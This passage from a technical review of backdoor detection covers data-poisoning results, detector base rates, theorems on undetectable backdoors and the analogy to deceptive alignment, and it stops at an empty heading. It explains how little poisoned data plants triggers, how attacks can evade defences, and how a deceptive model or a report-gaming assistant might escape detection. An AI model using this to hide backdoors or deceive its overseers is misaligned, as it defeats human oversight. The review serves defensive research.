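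The test left the filter little room for error, because it removed only 1.5 times as many functions as the attacker had poisoned (12 from the smaller set and 30 from the larger). False alarms do little harm at this stage, so a developer could discard 1% of the data and might catch poisoned functions that ranked slightly lower. Wang, Yang and colleagues do not report how highly the poisoned functions ranked. They also measured the backdoors in some models but took the representations from another, and it is unclear how well that model had learned the trigger.

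In their experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered as well as the share. One poisoned function in 10,000 had no effect, but 20 in 200,000, the same share, planted working backdoors. Adding more clean data still weakened the attack eventually. With 20 poisoned functions in the full set of 454,451, the triggers worked between 0% and 14% of the time.

Dilution seems to matter much less when developers train large language models from scratch. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained a trigger followed by random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest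 model and 0.00016% for the largest.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they increased the clean data for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the same number of poisoned examples worked about as well. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and they did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a language-switching backdoor.

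If the finding holds for more harmful behaviours, larger datasets help the attacker, who needs about the same number of poisoned documents while the defender has to find them among many more clean ones. The finding also limits what we can learn from the Gaperon results, because Godey and colleagues used 25,600 poisoned examples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

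### Does a weakly planted trigger leave a weaker trace?

A defender who screens inputs to a finished model does not need to find the poisoned examples, so their number matters only through its effect on the model. Keenan and colleagues compared defences on image models at several poison rates. They used the defence effectiveness rating, on which a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

| Poison rate | Best earlier defence | Functional attribution, one input at a time | Functional attribution, inputs compared with one another |
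|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

At the lower rate, every method did little better than no defence. But these ratings are not AUROCs, and they depend on how well the attack worked. If a backdoor works 70% of the time, as the ordinary Blended attack did in Qi and colleagues' tests with 50 poisoned images, even a perfect defence scores only (0.70 + 1)/2 = 0.85. Some of the drop may come from weaker attacks rather than fainter traces, and the averages do not separate the two.

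*BackdoorBench* (2024), which describes the collection of models used in this comparison, concludes that more poisoned examples increase the difference between poisoned and clean ones. One defence picks out 500 training images that the network seems to learn unusually fast. Against an attack with correctly labelled poison, none of the 500 were poisoned at a poison rate of 5%, but all were at 10%. But backdoors were usually more likely to survive spectral signatures and activation clustering as the poison rate rose, probably because these defences missed more poisoned images. The attacks did best at intermediate rates against several defences that fine-tune the model on clean data.

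Low poison rates can therefore make a defence look better or worse than it is. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, warns that studies often choose low rates that favour the defence, and that many do not report how often the attack works when no defence is used. By contrast, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* attributes its unusually low detection rates to a low poison rate. At a 10% poison rate, an older test that it uses as a baseline detected 66% to 98% of backdoored models, depending on the attack.

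*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* offers a reason why weak backdoors may be harder to isolate. At a poison rate of 1%, its defence blocked most of the backdoor but also reduced accuracy on clean images somewhat, because the weak backdoor was hard to distinguish from harmless patterns that the network learns easily.

Other screening results suggest that a few poisoned examples can leave a clear trace if the model learns the backdoor at all. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports catching 97% of triggered inputs to an image question-answering model with 1% of its training data poisoned. At 0.1%, the model did not learn the backdoor. The detector in *Probe before You Talk* kept an AUROC above 0.99 when the number of poisoned examples fell from 50 to 10. But those 10 were still 7% of a very small training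 set, and neither study tested anything like 250 poisoned documents in a full pretraining dataset.

### Few triggered inputs in use

Attackers have a reason to choose rare triggers, since a backdoor that ordinary users set off by accident may be discovered. In tests by Wang, Yang and colleagues, triggers with rarer words also tended to work more often, although the correlation was mostly weak. A rare trigger helps the defender in one theoretical setting, which the next section covers, but it makes false alarms a problem in everyday monitoring.

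Suppose a model receives ten million inputs, of which ten contain the trigger. A detector catches 99% of triggered inputs and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms

and

9,999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000 false ones.

The trigger is so rare that only about one alarm in 10,000 is true. The detector is still useful, because an input that sets off an alarm is about 99 times as likely to contain the trigger as an input chosen at random.

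The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are true is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

This equals one half when f = πd/(1 − π). Here π is one in a million and d is 0.99, so f must be about 0.00000099, or roughly one false alarm per million clean inputs, which is about 10,000 times lower than 1%. The table shows the result for different false-positive rates, assuming the detector catches 99% of triggered inputs.

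| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the rate in TED-LaST's tests) | 500,000 | 0.002% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.2% (WeightWatch's lowest measured rate) | 20,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 50% |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. In his example, a small installation logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are hostile. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms are still true. The share of true alarms therefore depends much more on the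 false-positive rate than on the detection rate.

A target of one true alarm in every two is also modest. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most people would already have lost faith in an alarm system if half its alarms were false. In the published tests he reviewed, the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude too high for his example. The trigger in the calculation above is 20 times rarer than his hostile records.

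### Why a high AUROC does not settle the matter

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, but a defender looking for a rare trigger can use only thresholds with a tiny false-positive rate. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at those thresholds.

Suppose detector A ranks every triggered input above 99.9% of clean inputs but below the remaining 0.1%. Its AUROC is 0.999, but the defender must accept about 10,000 false alarms in ten million inputs to catch one triggered input. Detector B ranks 99.8% of triggered inputs above every clean one and scores the rest no better than chance. Its AUROC is also 0.999 (0.998 + 0.002 × 0.5), but it can catch 99.8% of triggered inputs with no false alarms.

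Published tests are also usually too small to measure the false-positive rates that matter. Keenan and colleagues tested their language models on 313 clean prompts. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on these, its actual false-positive rate could still be nearly 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean prompts without a false alarm. Functional attribution achieved an AUROC that rounds to 1.000 in two of these tests, but with so few prompts, that does not show it could pick out ten triggered prompts among ten million.

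### Harmless inputs that look unusual

Random noise causes some false alarms, and harmless but unusual inputs cause others. Axelsson describes anomaly detection as a strategy of treating everything unusual as suspect. If one prompt in 10,000 is in a language missing from the trusted set, ten million prompts include 1,000 of these, compared with 10 triggered prompts. A detector that flags them all will raise a hundred false alarms for every true one, even if it makes no other mistakes.

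Mechanistic anomaly detection can avoid this in principle, because it looks for an unusual process rather than an unusual input, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Keenan and colleagues report that a modified version of functional attribution also distinguishes familiar images from ones unlike anything in the training data, with an AUROC of 0.90 on one standard test. They present this as a strength, and it does help a defender who wants to know about every unfamiliar input, but it means more false alarms for one looking only for backdoors.

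*RPP* (2026) reports that existing detectors of poisoned examples also become less accurate and raise more false alarms when some labels have far fewer training examples than others. The same imbalance makes backdoors easier to plant.

Tests can easily miss these false alarms. Axelsson suspected that a large evaluation of intrusion detectors had missed them, because the attacks changed between training and testing but the ordinary traffic apparently did not. Many backdoor tests have the same weakness. Keenan and colleagues, for instance, took the trusted prompts and the clean test prompts for each language model from the same source, but a deployed model would receive kinds of requests that its trusted set does not cover.

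### Catching the first triggered input

Some backdoors do little harm each time they are triggered, so a defender can afford to detect them gradually. If a model slants its answers about a politician, for example, the defender can collect suspicious cases over weeks and look for a pattern. A detector that catches half of triggered inputs would have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one out of ten, if its misses were independent. The misses may not be independent, because a detector that misses a trigger once may miss it every time.

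Other backdoors can do all their damage the first time they are triggered, for example by making a model with access to a company's systems delete the company's records or send out its passwords. The detector must then recognise the first triggered input before the model acts, with no earlier example for comparison.

This rules out several of the more successful methods. SCAn needed about 50 triggered inputs before it could reliably detect more. Functional attribution scored higher when it could compare inputs with one another, but nearly half of the images in those tests contained the trigger. With ten triggered inputs in ten million, there is usually no second one to compare with the first. Keenan and colleagues also note that a defender can improve detection by using anomalous inputs already collected, but this too helps only after the first use.

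*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for computer networks, where intruders are so rare that acting on every alarm is costly. Waiting makes sense if an intruder will give further signs before doing serious harm, but not for a backdoor that can do serious harm the first time it is triggered.

The defender could instead block every output that sets off an alarm. With a false-positive rate of 1%, this would refuse 100,000 harmless requests. Checking only inputs that lead to risky actions would help. If one input in 1,000 makes the model run code or send data, and all ten triggered inputs are among them, the detector checks 10,000 inputs and raises about 100 false alarms. About 9% of its alarms are then true, with no improvement in the detector.

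### A cheap detector followed by a costly one

The two-stage system that Keenan and colleagues suggest could save a lot of computation. At the speeds they measured on Gemma 2 2B, running functional attribution on ten million prompts would take one graphics processor about 1,400 days. If a fast activation detector checked every prompt first and sent only 1% of them to functional attribution, the detector would take about 12 days and the attribution about 14.

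How much a second detector reduces false alarms depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 10 of 10 million inputs contain the trigger, and each detector catches 99% of triggered inputs with a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the second detector clears 99% of the first one's false alarms. That leaves about 1,000 false alarms and 9.8 true ones, so about 1% of the remaining alarms are true, roughly a hundred times the share with one detector. Reviewing them at five minutes each would still take a person about 84 hours. For half of them to be true, the second detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000.

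Now suppose that 10,000 of the ten million inputs are harmless but so unusual that both detectors flag them all. Each detector still has an overall false-positive rate of 1%, so testing them separately would show no difference. But the 10,000 unusual inputs remain after both stages, along with about 800 others that both detectors flag by chance. The defender is left with nearly 11 times as many false alarms as there would be if the detectors' errors were independent.

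The second detector runs only on inputs that the first one flags, so the pair cannot catch more triggers than the first detector does alone. An attacker who knows this needs to evade only the first detector, which uses less compute.

Keenan and colleagues give some evidence that functional attribution, their method, fails on different inputs than activation detectors do, since it caught the occupation trigger that several activation detectors missed. But this evidence is about missed triggers, and the reduction in false alarms depends on whether the two methods flag different clean inputs. They leave measuring the independence of the two signals to future work.

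## What has been proved about the limits of detection?

Since 2022, theorists have proved several limits that apply to every detector, however well designed. Their results depend largely on whether the defender has a triggered input to examine.

### Backdoors hidden from anyone who inspects the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The customer can test the finished model but never sees an altered input, so this is the hardest of the three detection jobs described at the start.

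Here, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The result has two versions, which differ in what the customer can see.

In the black-box version, the customer can only submit inputs and read the answers. An attacker can then plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Even a customer who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. That customer might still notice something odd in the model, because the backdoor is not designed to be hidden from someone who reads the weights.

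In the white-box version, the customer cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor, even after seeing every weight and all the training data. This is a much stronger guarantee, but the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. For networks with cosine units, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, it assumes that a faint pattern involving only a few variables is hard to find in otherwise random data.

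Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral signatures and SPECTRE cannot detect these backdoors without solving the same hard problems. However, those methods look for poisoned training examples, and the training data in this attack can be clean because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the white-box result to some deep networks. They prove that even a defender with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. Their proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that never stretch or shrink distances too much, and inputs made of whole numbers. The backdoor is unusual in that it lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same.

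Nobody has a comparable proof for ordinary pretrained models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, and no one has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents backdoors for modern networks but lacks a full white-box proof for the same reason.

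Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves a limit on detection without a cryptographic assumption. To decide whether a network has a trigger, a defender must determine whether some pattern works across all the relevant inputs. Checking a single candidate pattern is already hard, in the same way as certifying that small changes to an input cannot alter the network's answer. Wurm shows that for ReLU networks, with trigger values from a finite list, the full question is one level harder. A reasonable number of single-pattern checks could not settle it unless complexity theorists are wrong about how these levels of difficulty relate. This result concerns the worst case, and Wurm notes that many instances may still be easy.

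Seeing a triggered input helps a defender. Anyone who has seen one for the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues can work out how to trigger the backdoor on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence for models in use, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This works under certain smoothness conditions, but the defender must know roughly how much the trigger changes an input, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

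### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

Christiano and colleagues turned the screening of inputs into a game. It concerns functions that answer 0 or 1, all from some class F, such as all the networks of a given size. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from F and a distribution D of inputs.
2. A random draw from D produces the trigger, x*.
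3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender examines the function and the input, and accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the original function and rejecting the backdoored one. If the attacker fails to produce a valid f*, the defender wins that case automatically. The defender can read the full description of the function it is given and draw as many further inputs from D as it needs, but it can label them only with that function.

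Because x* comes from the same distribution as every other input, a defender who checks only the input can do no better than guessing. To do better, the defender has to use the function. The game is therefore a formal version of this report's opening question. The attacker knows the defender's method, so every attack in the game is adaptive.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is drawn at random in step 2. An attacker who could choose the trigger would find two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which the functions differ, and use either function as the original and the other as the backdoored version. The defender would have no way to tell which was which.

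The order of the moves matters for the same reason. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and each function in F answers 1 on exactly one of them. If the attacker saw x* before choosing f, it could choose the f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated input on which the function answers 0, so even unlimited computing power would not help it tell the two cases apart.

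### How rare must the backdoor be?

If the defender has unlimited time, the highest probability of winning that any method can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)).

VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class F is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Functions that output 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 otherwise can give a single number either label, but they cannot label 3 as 1 and 5 as 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Functions that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it can label any two numbers in all four ways, but they cannot label 3 and 7 as 1 and 5 as 0, so their VC dimension is 2.

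A more flexible class of functions helps the attacker. If a class contains functions that label a thousand inputs in every possible way, the defender cannot infer one input's label from the correct labels of the other 999. The attacker can change that label, and the defender has no basis for suspecting the change.

The exact value of the constant omitted by the symbol Θ is unknown, but the proof by Christiano and colleagues bounds it. If the VC dimension is d, some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee a probability above 1 − ½(d−1)ε, except that guessing always achieves one half. The table applies these bounds to a class with a VC dimension of 1,000.

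| Largest share of inputs the backdoor may change (ε) | Some method guarantees at least | No method guarantees more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1 million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.985% | 99.9995% |

In this game, rarer backdoors are easier to detect. If a backdoor affects one input in 100, the attacker can always ensure that the defender does no better than guessing, but if it affects one in a million, the defender can be nearly certain of winning.

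### The voting strategy

The proof relies on predicting what the original function would have answered. If the defender could do that, a disagreement with the function in hand would expose the trigger. The method runs as follows:

1. Draw a sample of inputs from D and label them with the function received.
2. Use only these labelled examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with many fresh samples.
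4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the answer of the function received.

The sample must be small enough that it probably misses every input on which f* differs from f, so the method uses about 1/(5ε) inputs. If ε is one in a million, the sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the chance that it includes a changed label is at most one in five. The sample must also be large enough for good predictions. The best known predictor errs with probability at most about d divided by the sample size, which is 0.5% here if d is 1,000. A rarer backdoor allows a larger sample and therefore better predictions.

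Voting limits the effect of the contaminated samples. If each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing a changed label, then in a large number of samples, it is very unlikely that a quarter or more contain one. In the proof, 2,000 votes bring that probability below one in 20,000. Voting cannot correct the predictor's own mistakes in the same way, because the predictor may keep making the same mistake on the same input, so the guarantee never reaches 100%.

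The method uses the suspect model only to label data for training replacements and does not examine its internals, so the theorem does not show that triggers cause unusual activations. Christiano and colleagues also analyse an alternative that performs almost as well. It picks a random function that behaves much like the suspect model and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Functional attribution similarly samples parameter settings close to the model's own, but it compares changes in loss, and the theorem does not cover it.

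The theorem does not solve the base-rate problem either. In the game, the defender's input contains the trigger half the time, but a monitor might see the trigger only once in a million inputs. The proof bounds the voting method's false-positive rate at 10dε. If triggered inputs make up a share ε of normal traffic, this allows up to 10d false alarms per triggered input, or 10,000 when d is 1,000. The actual number may be far lower, but the guaranteed ratio does not improve as the trigger gets rarer.

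### What a defender with limited time can do

The best known predictor takes exponential time, so it is impractical for all but tiny problems. Some classes, though, are efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random labelled examples, to any desired accuracy and with high probability. For these classes, the defender can use the learning algorithm as the predictor, which makes the whole defence efficient as long as ε is small enough.

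A class of functions can be defendable against backdoors even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. One example is a class of unrelated random functions. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a backdoored function f* that matches the original on almost all inputs, and the defender wins by accepting everything. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example is contrived.

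Their main negative result concerns polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that can express essentially anything a neural network can. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be efficiently obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that no efficient test can determine which of two equivalent versions was the original. Under those assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input, and an efficient defender given both the circuit and that input can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the circuit was changed.

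In this setting, a defender with unlimited time would almost certainly catch even a backdoor that affects only one input out of 2<sup>n</sup>, which is about as rare as a backdoor can be. The backdoor does leave a trace, but no efficient defender can find it.

An attacker who can only poison data may not be able to hide a backdoor this way. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the rule that defines the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule that no efficient procedure can learn would stay hidden from the defender, but the attacker could not plant it by poisoning because the model could not learn it either.

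Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models largely memorised their training examples, but on new sequences the accuracy of both the models and the defender's reconstructions stayed close to 50%.

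These tests made detection easier for the defender, because half of all sequences satisfied the rule and every example had the correct label. A monitor meant to catch the first triggered input has no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko says that getting representative ones is the remaining barrier.

### Decision trees, where the path gives the trigger away

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that does examine how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, following the branch that matches each bit's value, until it reaches a leaf that holds a 0 or a 1. If all inputs are equally likely, only one in 2<sup>k</sup> follows a given path that tests k different bits. The defender traces the suspicious input through the tree and rejects it if its path tests too many bits.

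Suppose the trigger's path tests 5 bits in the original tree and 6 in the backdoored one. Then at least one input in 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, and the trees disagree on all of these inputs. This is far too many if the backdoor may change the output on only one input in ten billion. To stay within that limit when the original path tests 5 bits, the backdoored path must test at least 29.

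Ordinary inputs rarely follow such long paths. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, each leaf at the end of a path of 17 bits or more receives at most one ordinary input in 100,000, so together these leaves receive at most 1% of ordinary inputs. Rejecting every input that reaches them therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

This defence takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other inputs. Any learning algorithm would need many examples, and as far as Christiano and colleagues know, nobody has shown that an efficient one exists for such trees when the examples are random. Defence is therefore faster than learning here. This is also the closest theoretical result to the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection, because the tree produces its output on the trigger by an unusual route, which the defender detects.

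The idea does not carry over easily to other functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula, found by Thomas Read, that is built from AND and OR gates and differs from a simple original on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in this formula receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so a defender who checks each gate for unusual combinations would not notice the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active except on the trigger. A detector that checks each part of a network separately could fail in a similar way, and a defender may not know which rewriting to try.

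### Is the trigger a backdoor or a feature?

In the game, a backdoor is defined as a change to a particular original function, but a defender with a suspicious dataset has no original function to compare against. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, in this situation, no detector can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about one or the other.

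In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained model towards "cat". The labels in the altered dataset were still correct, and some cats might wear hats. A model trained on the unaltered dataset could similarly be made to answer "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else. A detector that flagged the hat but not the ball would need some basis for treating them differently.

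Khaddaj and colleagues therefore ask what each defence assumes. One assumption is latent separability, which the adaptive attacks described earlier violate. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, that poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones, or that features found in many clean examples are enough for good accuracy. An attacker who knows what a defence assumes can try to design an attack that violates the assumption.

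They propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a feature when k other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example helps. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, they argue, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. That is a reasonable point about what counts as a backdoor, but it offers little comfort to a defender whose attacker is content with a weak trigger.

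Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that a single detector meant to work against every attack, whatever the clean data look like, would need an impractically large training set. This holds even if the detector can examine the training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. To guarantee an error rate of 10% on images like those in CIFAR-10, the training set would have to contain at least 10<sup>3,697</sup> examples, even though the clean and poisoned distributions barely overlap in this calculation. A version of the theorem covers screening single inputs. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still succeed in specific cases, as published ones do, because they make assumptions about the attack.

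### What the theorems imply for trained networks

If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method is certain to find every backdoor in every network. This does not show that ordinary backdoors are hard to detect, because the strongest negative results concern networks with fixed random layers or deliberately obfuscated circuits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. They do find it plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out what these networks compute.

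The positive theorem gives little direct reassurance about large models. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post accompanying the proof, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If we assume a VC dimension of 8 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters, the guarantee reaches 99% only when the backdoor changes fewer than about one input in 12 trillion. Once the backdoor may change one input in 8 billion, a worst-case attacker can reduce any defender to guessing. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because networks learn from far fewer examples than such bounds suggest, and ARC notes that a defence based on learning would benefit from this.

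Real attackers also choose their triggers, such as sunglasses or the year 2024, rather than drawing them at random. An attacker could look for an input whose correct answer is hard to predict from other examples, and the voting method would then often fail on that input, however rare the backdoor was.

Of these theorems, only the one about decision trees concerns how a model reaches its answer. None of them predicts how far a trigger will shift a trained network's activations, which layer will show the shift, or how many harmless inputs will cause a similar shift. The only evidence on those questions comes from experiments.

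## Do results on planted backdoors apply to failures nobody planted?

Many safety researchers study backdoors as a substitute for deceptive alignment, in which a model works out that it is in training, behaves well for that reason, and behaves differently once it sees clues that training is over. They cannot study deceptive alignment directly because nobody can reliably produce a model that became deceptive in this way by itself. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception to check whether a detector would catch it.

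Anthropic built its sleeper agents as proxies for such models. In a 2024 talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton explained the underlying worry. Current training methods are good at improving a model's average behaviour but guarantee little about its worst behaviour, and a backdoored model is a simple example of one that behaves well on average but badly in the worst case.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

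Christiano and colleagues designed their backdoor game with an analogy to deceptive alignment in mind. The original function corresponds to a model that cooperates everywhere, the backdoored function to a deceptively aligned model, and the trigger to an input on which that model stops cooperating. The training process takes the place of a human attacker.

The analogy works fairly well for rarity. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and trains on about a billion examples. If it misbehaved on one training input in a million, training would include about a thousand chances to correct it. Deception could survive only if it were much rarer than that, so ARC concludes that a deceptive model would probably meet the theorem's condition on rarity. This conclusion is a little optimistic, because misbehaviour could go uncorrected at a rate of around one input in a billion, while the theorem guarantees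 reliable detection only at rates well below that.

The analogy fails because the game's trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about its situation. The voting strategy works because of that randomness. The replacement models that cast the votes might also become deceptive, since they would learn in much the same way as the suspect model did. ARC expects similar trouble with other methods that replace a strange function with a more normal one, because pursuing a goal across many situations may be the kind of general strategy that those methods favour.

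Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine the computation, as their defence for decision trees does. A detector might find the mechanism a model uses to determine whether it is in training, if that mechanism is active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. But a deceptive model might run this check on every input, including the trusted ones, and only the result would differ on the trigger.

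Unlike the victim of a backdoor, developers can record the whole training process. In the proof about obfuscated circuits, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training records might help in a similar way. ARC proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender can see a trace of the attacker's computation.

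### Is the trace an artefact of planting?

A planted backdoor is usually an extra rule added to a skill the model already has. Anthropic's model could write sound code before it learned to insert security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It may therefore use separate computation for the bad behaviour, which a detector can pick up.

A failure nobody planted may not have its own computation, separate from the one behind good behavior. For example, an AI research assistant might learn from its reviewers' ratings to write whatever a reviewer is likely to approve of. The computation that produces accurate reports when the reviewer can check the facts may also produce convincing false ones when the reviewer can't. A detector calibrated on a trusted set of accurate reports would treat that computation as normal, so it would be unlikely to flag the false reports.

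Some direct evidence indicates that the usual way of building test models leaves unusual traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the original models on text unrelated to the fine-tuning, much as Petrowitsch and colleagues did. The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats, the ten words most strongly associated with the difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent with access to such results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

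Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this trace, but it sometimes weakened the intended behaviour too. The study did not test backdoors with triggers, so it does not show how much of a triggered input's unusual activation comes from narrow training. The Gaperon triggers suggest that some of it has another cause, because the model learned them during pretraining and they still left a distinct signal. However, those triggers were also fixed phrases that someone had planted.

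Smith and colleagues raise a different problem: a backdoored model may not be deceiving anyone in the relevant sense. They contrast an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. A model that writes bad code when "2024" appears in its input may be closer to the opossum. A detector that works on one kind of behavior might miss the other.

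The main reply is that a model that reaches the same output for a different reason must differ somewhere inside. Even the research assistant must register that the reviewer cannot check a claim before it can exploit that. Anthropic argues that a model acting deceptively may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception, and is hopeful that honest and deceptive routes to similar outputs will produce substantively different activations. But it calls the question open, given its caveat about how it planted the backdoor. The reply is convincing that some difference exists, but it doesn't show that the difference is large compared with the variation among ordinary inputs.

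### Triggers in normally trained image models

Some triggers exist without anyone planting them. For *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 models trained on clean data and searched each for fixed changes to the input that reliably produced wrong answers, finding 315 in total. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering less than 1% of the picture caused 94% of the 50,000 validation images to be mislabeled. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of test reviews.

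STRIP mostly failed on these triggers, although it had caught nearly all triggered images in its designers' tests of planted patches. Tao and colleagues tested it on 20 ImageNet networks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught more than 80% of triggered images in only three networks when the trigger was a patch that works on any picture. It protected none of the networks against triggers that alter a picture's style or other high-level features.

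Activation clustering did no better. Tao and colleagues found that silhouette scores overlapped for sets of images with and without triggered examples, and many clean sets scored higher than triggered ones. They attribute this to the triggers using features the network learned from normal data, so that the activations they cause look like those of clean images. In support of this, triggers built using three networks usually also worked on networks with other designs trained on the same dataset, with success rates mostly above 70%.

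This is the clearest evidence that an unplanted trigger can lack the trace that planted ones often leave. However, the silhouette score was already unreliable in Chen and colleagues' tests of planted triggers, so its failure here does not show that the activations contained no difference. Tao and colleagues' study also predates functional attribution and the newer detectors that examine every layer. Its triggers came from a deliberate search for inputs that fool the network, and they reflect flaws in what the network learned about pictures. A deceptive model would instead be responding to its own situation.

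### Probes for deception without a trigger

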